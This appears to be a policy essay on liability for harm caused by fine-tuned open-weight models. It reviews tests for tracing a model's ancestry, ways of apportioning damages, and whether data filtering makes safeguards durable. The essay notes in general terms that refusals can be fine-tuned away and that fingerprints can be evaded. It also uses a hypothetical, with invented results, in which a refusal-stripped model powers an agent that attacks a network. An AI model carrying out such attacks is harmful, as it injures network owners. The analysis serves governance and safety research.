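Some tests for whether one model was derived from another need only the suspect model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues send the same random prompts to the suspect and its possible source, and count how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. They then check whether the two agree more often than the suspect does with several unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches were correct.

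Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether one model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might catch exam cheats. They give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and select those on which it gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered. They discard questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, then ask the suspect model the best 40. In one example, a model derived from the original gave the same answer to 39 of the 40, while an unrelated model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

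Across 770 pairs of models, this test caught 87.8 percent of related pairs while wrongly matching 1 percent of unrelated ones. Four older tests, including one by Nikolić and colleagues, caught 7 to 19 percent at the same rate of false matches. Much of the gap came from prompt formats. When the researchers sent every model plain text without the usual chat formatting, the best older test caught 81.6 percent.

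With a 1 percent error rate, how much a match proves depends on how the outsider uses the test. An outsider who knows nothing and compares C's agent with 50 base models, one of which is the true ancestor, should expect 0.88 correct matches and 0.49 false ones, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. If C's code already suggests a 50 percent chance that A's model is the ancestor, a match raises the probability to about 99 percent. These tests are therefore much better at confirming a suspicion than at finding a defendant. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should rely on a score alone for attribution or enforcement.

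Experts can trace a model's parent better when they have the weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples taken from the same positions in each model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model in about two minutes. In their test on real models with documented parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be close to 3 percent. The tool gives no result when the evidence is inconclusive, which suits a court better than a forced guess.

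None of these results involves a fine-tuner trying hard to hide a model's origin. Zhang's and Nikolić's teams assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test. Bin Adil and Aamir note that someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of their four signals, and that published attacks have beaten fingerprints once thought robust. Such attacks take some skill, and a fine-tuner that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to attempt them.

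The original developer's records offer another way to trace a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact statistical tests of whether one model was trained independently of another. The tests are costly and require the original developer's training data, which developers may refuse to disclose because of copyright claims or competition. A developer wrongly accused of having trained the ancestor model would have a good reason to cooperate.

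### Where merging and distillation break the trail

A merged model combines the weights of several others, usually as a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir can often recover the recipe. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are samples from its parents, then approximately

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

The parents of a merged model usually descend from the same base, so their weights are nearly identical and an ordinary fit of each parent's share produces noise. Forcing the shares to add up to one makes the fit compare only how each parent differs from the others, which is distinctive. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

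The method works only if someone names the candidate parents. When the researchers left a model's true parent off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. The shares also measure where a model's weights came from, not which parent caused the harm. If a merged model takes 64 percent of its weights from a harmless parent and 36 percent from one without refusals, the second parent may be the whole cause of an accident. Evidence on image generators is weaker still. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 models, five of them merges, and found a correlation of only 0.46 between the distance separating two models' fingerprints and their distance on the known family tree.

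Distillation is harder to detect because it copies no weights. A firm trains its own "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student can learn the teacher's abilities this way, but comparing the two models' weights cannot detect the distillation. The question-based test of Zhang and colleagues also misses the teacher, because it links a distilled model to the base model that its maker retrained.

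A teacher can leave a trace in its students if its developer watermarks its text by nudging the choice of words in a secret pattern. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students on watermarked mathematical reasoning and detected 45 to 79 percent of them, depending on the watermark's settings, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The previous best method detected 1.3 to 29 percent. Watermarking suits a company that serves its model through an interface, but someone who downloads A's weights controls how the model picks its words and can leave the watermark out.

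Detection is less consistent without a watermark. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect detection, but only for one pairing of teacher and student. In most cases, investigators would be able to trace the harm only as far back as the firm that trained the student. That is tolerable, since that firm chose the training data and could have added its own refusals, as A did.

| Test | What the tester needs | Accuracy | Main gap |
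|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models | Finds 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of matches correct | Weak when prompt formats differ |
| Zhang and colleagues | A's weights and the suspect's answers | Finds 87.8%, with 1% false positives | Deliberate evasion |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Both sets of weights | 13 of 13 parents; no false positives in 107 | Small sample; misses distillation |
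| Chang and colleagues | The suspect's answers and the teacher's watermark key | Finds 45–79%, with 0.1% false positives | Needs a watermarked teacher |

### Comparing A's model with B's version

Once the ancestor is known, experts can measure what each firm added. They could rebuild the outsider's network, run C's agent on it many times, and swap one component at a time. Suppose they get these results, which are invented:

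| Model in C's agent | Outside networks | Successful attacks in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A's original | Open | 10 |
| B's version | Open | 40 |
| B's version | Blocked | 0 |
| An older, weaker model without refusals | Open | 0 |

A's original model sometimes fails to refuse, so the attack can happen without B. It requires both A's capable model and C's failure to block outside networks.

An expert for A would argue that B's change added 30 of the 40 successes, so B should bear 75 percent, or $7.5 million, leaving $1.25 million each for A and C. Another expert could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the three firms' contributions in every possible order, records how much the success rate rises with each addition, and averages each firm's increases. This gives A and C 37.5 percent each and B only 25 percent, because A and C could cause some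 attacks without B.

The two methods therefore give B a share of $7.5 million or $2.5 million from the same measurements, which don't show which share is right. If B is bankrupt and liability is several, the outsider recovers $2.5 million under the first method and $7.5 million under the second. If liability is instead joint and several with contribution, the outsider recovers everything, and A and C bear $5 million each under both methods.

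A court would probably use these results only for contribution, because they show how each change affected the risk of an attack rather than which part of the damage each firm caused.

Public tests sometimes already show what the original model could do. UK and US government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. If someone fine-tuned Kimi K3 to remove its refusals and it then broke into a network, these results would suggest that the fine-tuner had changed little.

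Few disputes have got as far as such evidence. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) found that verifiable cases of fine-tuners causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

### How easily fine-tuning undoes safeguards

Tracing the model to A does little for safety if A could not have prevented the harm. Refusals, the safeguard in the running example, are among the least durable. According to Williams and colleagues, others can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Filters that A ships alongside the model are weaker still, because anyone running the model can switch them off.

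Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. There are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

Making refusals harder to remove still helps with some users. It protects a clinic that fine-tunes a model on patient letters from removing them by accident, and a casual misuser may give up. B, however, removes refusals on purpose and can keep training until they are gone. The earlier example assumed that A's $0.3 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. If B can undo that reduction with a few more hours of training, the precaution prevents nothing, and making A liable affects only whether it publishes the model.

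A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. This should last longer, because a fine-tuner then has to teach the model something new instead of unlocking knowledge it already contains. Casper and colleagues report mixed results. Filtering out material from whole scientific fields, such as those related to biological weapons, has produced more durable safeguards. One method took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering doesn't seem to work for simpler tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

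Whether developers should filter out hacking ability is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. B's customers, who test their own security, would want a model that can find flaws and help fix them, and A's filtering would have removed that ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

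The filtering made the model fail about twice as often, but the general improvement between versions raised the score far more than the filtering lowered it. A developer that filters its data can therefore still release a model much more dangerous than its last one. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot trained it, and a fine-tuner with its own hacking material might regain some of the lost points.

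If we make the crude assumption that the chance of an accident is proportional to the score on the hacking test, cutting the score from 90.5 to 81 would lower a 20 percent chance to 17.9 percent and save $0.21 million in expected harm. That is less than the cost of a $0.3 million precaution. But if 50 fine-tuners each build a similar agent, the same filtering would save $10.5 million, because every copy inherits it.

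This is the best case for making A liable. Nobody else can take a precaution that reaches every copy. Moonshot's example also shows that a developer can filter out hacking data and still have a product to sell, since the company says its new model rivals the leading American ones at coding. Liability could therefore improve safety somewhat by influencing what A teaches the model and whether A publishes it. Encouraging A to strengthen refusals would add very little protection against a fine-tuner like B.

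Moonshot acted without any Superfund-style rule, amid public alarm about AI-assisted hacking. Liability may matter more for developers that face less publicity.

### Anonymous, penniless and foreign defendants

Even a complete record of a model's lineage may lead to someone who cannot pay. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that hobbyists and students do it as well as companies. Some are identified only by an account name, which is not enough for serving court papers.

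The developer may be out of reach too. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so an American who won damages against it would have to find its assets in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Even a successful claim would leave copies of the model in circulation.

Joint and several liability gives C a reason to choose a developer that courts can reach, just as it gives C a reason to choose partners with money. If B is bankrupt and A can pay, C bears $5 million of the outsider's loss. If A is also out of reach, C bears all $10 million. With a 20 percent chance of an accident, choosing a model from a developer that a court can reach is therefore worth $1 million to C. Under several liability, C owes $3.33 million either way, so it has no such reason to prefer a reachable developer. The effect depends on C having $10 million to lose.

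That $1 million is also the nearest thing to a price that could pass the cost of accidents back to A. A reachable developer could charge C for a supported version of its model and promise to share the liability. Licence terms are a poor substitute, because they are rarely passed down the chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models, which often forbid certain uses, were kept in only 4.2 percent of steps from a model to an application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications built on it that had a recognisable licence of their own had dropped StarCoder's. The study tracked labels, not legal obligations, so the terms may still bind some of those developers, but many will never have read them.

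Kimi K3 is a partial exception. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, its licence imposes commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model as a service. Moonshot could use such terms to collect money from large hosting companies, which are easy to find, but the terms would not reach B, which downloads the weights and adapts them itself.

### Free release and control

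Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against special treatment for publishers of free models. American courts once exempted charities from liability for their carelessness, on the theory that they did good for the public, but have since largely abandoned the idea. Choi argues that special treatment for open-source AI revives it. Giving a model away may be generous and useful, but the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply.

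The argument is sound and counts against blanket exemptions such as the one a Colorado committee approved in 2025, but Choi defends only a duty of care, which is a negligence standard. Under that standard, a charity that drives its van carefully does not pay for accidents caused by the person who later buys the van. Making A pay B's share when A is not at fault needs a further argument, such as that A can filter the data for every copy.

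*Responsibility follows control*, a mid-2026 essay by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, divides the duties more finely. Developers would be responsible for testing models and deciding to release them, hubs for recording where models came from, firms like C for what their agents can access, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers each have obligations. By this standard, C is the firm most exposed to liability, because it had the last chance to stop the attack.

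Making each party liable for what it controlled is a good guide to contribution between firms that can pay. It does not settle who bears the share of a firm that has vanished, because none of the remaining parties controlled what that firm did. If each party owes only for what it controlled, that share falls on the injured outsider, even though the outsider had no control over the harm.

The hubs' duty is the easiest to put into practice. Horwitz and colleagues counted more than 100,000 new models a month on Hugging Face in 2025. At two minutes per model, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool could check them all on about five ordinary computers running continuously. It would miss distilled models and some file formats, but showing a verified parent on most model pages would be much better than relying on an optional field.

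### Rules for fine-tuners

When a fine-tuner cannot pay for harm, lawmakers have options besides making the original developer liable. Williams and colleagues, writing about the EU and UK, consider regulating fine-tuners directly, requiring developers to guard against later modifications, or relying on softer tools such as guidance on how existing tort law applies. They would regulate a fine-tuner only if it has probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level and regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk. Applying rules to everyone who adapts a model would burden thousands of harmless projects.

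They expect that rules requiring developers to deal with modification risks will be necessary, and that fine-tuners may need rules too. B meets their first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether a regulator can find it. A regulator can stop a registered company that has no money, which a damages award cannot do, but neither works against an anonymous account.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuners should bear more liability. Current law tends to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model will do and how risky it is, and argues that liability should follow the power to control those changes. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout their work and would have to disclose risks and keep records.

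The record-keeping duty would be useful even when B is bankrupt. If B had to log its training data and test results, the experts comparing the two models could see what B intended to change, and C could read the risk disclosure before licensing the model. C would then have trouble claiming it didn't know about the missing refusals.

### Three ways to limit A's liability

If A is to remain liable for modified copies, the law could limit how long, for which harms, or after how much change.

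**A fixed period.** The ARCH Act's open-weight clause covers five years from release. A time limit lets A and its insurer estimate the total cost, and it need not weaken A's incentives much. If the harm a model does halves each year as people move to newer ones, 97 percent of it occurs in the first five years and 75 percent in the first two. The jump from 33 to 81 percent between two Kimi versions suggests that attackers would have good reason to switch quickly. But if harm stayed level for ten years, a five-year limit would cover only half of it, and later victims would have to collect from C. Five years seems a reasonable compromise, and two seems too short unless evidence shows that people abandon old models quickly.

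Limiting liability to harm that A could have foreseen would do little to protect A in this case, since B's change was foreseeable. The limit would matter for more unusual accidents, such as when a model fine-tuned to design packaging gives dangerous chemical advice. But A could then benefit from not looking for risks. Zhang's proposal for fine-tuners includes an objective standard of foreseeability. Under a similar standard, A's liability would depend on what a competent developer would have expected instead of what A actually knew, so A would gain nothing by skipping tests.

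A developer's liability could end once someone else had modified its model enough. Thresholds based on computing power would fail because fine-tuning can fall far below them. A better cut-off would depend on whether the model already had the ability that caused the harm. If a fine-tuner only removed the refusals from a model that could already break into networks, the developer would stay liable. If the fine-tuner took a model that could reach step 17 of a 32-step attack and trained it to finish all 32, the developer could argue that the decisive ability came from the fine-tuner.

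Fine-tuning complicates this because it adds ability at low cost. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most improvements to finished models were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. A developer should expect improvements of that size, so a sensible cut-off would test A's model after a modest, standard amount of fine-tuning, much as Aguirre would count a model as passive only if it stayed passive after small changes. Experts could run the test on the original weights after an accident, and A could run it before release to find out what it would be liable for.
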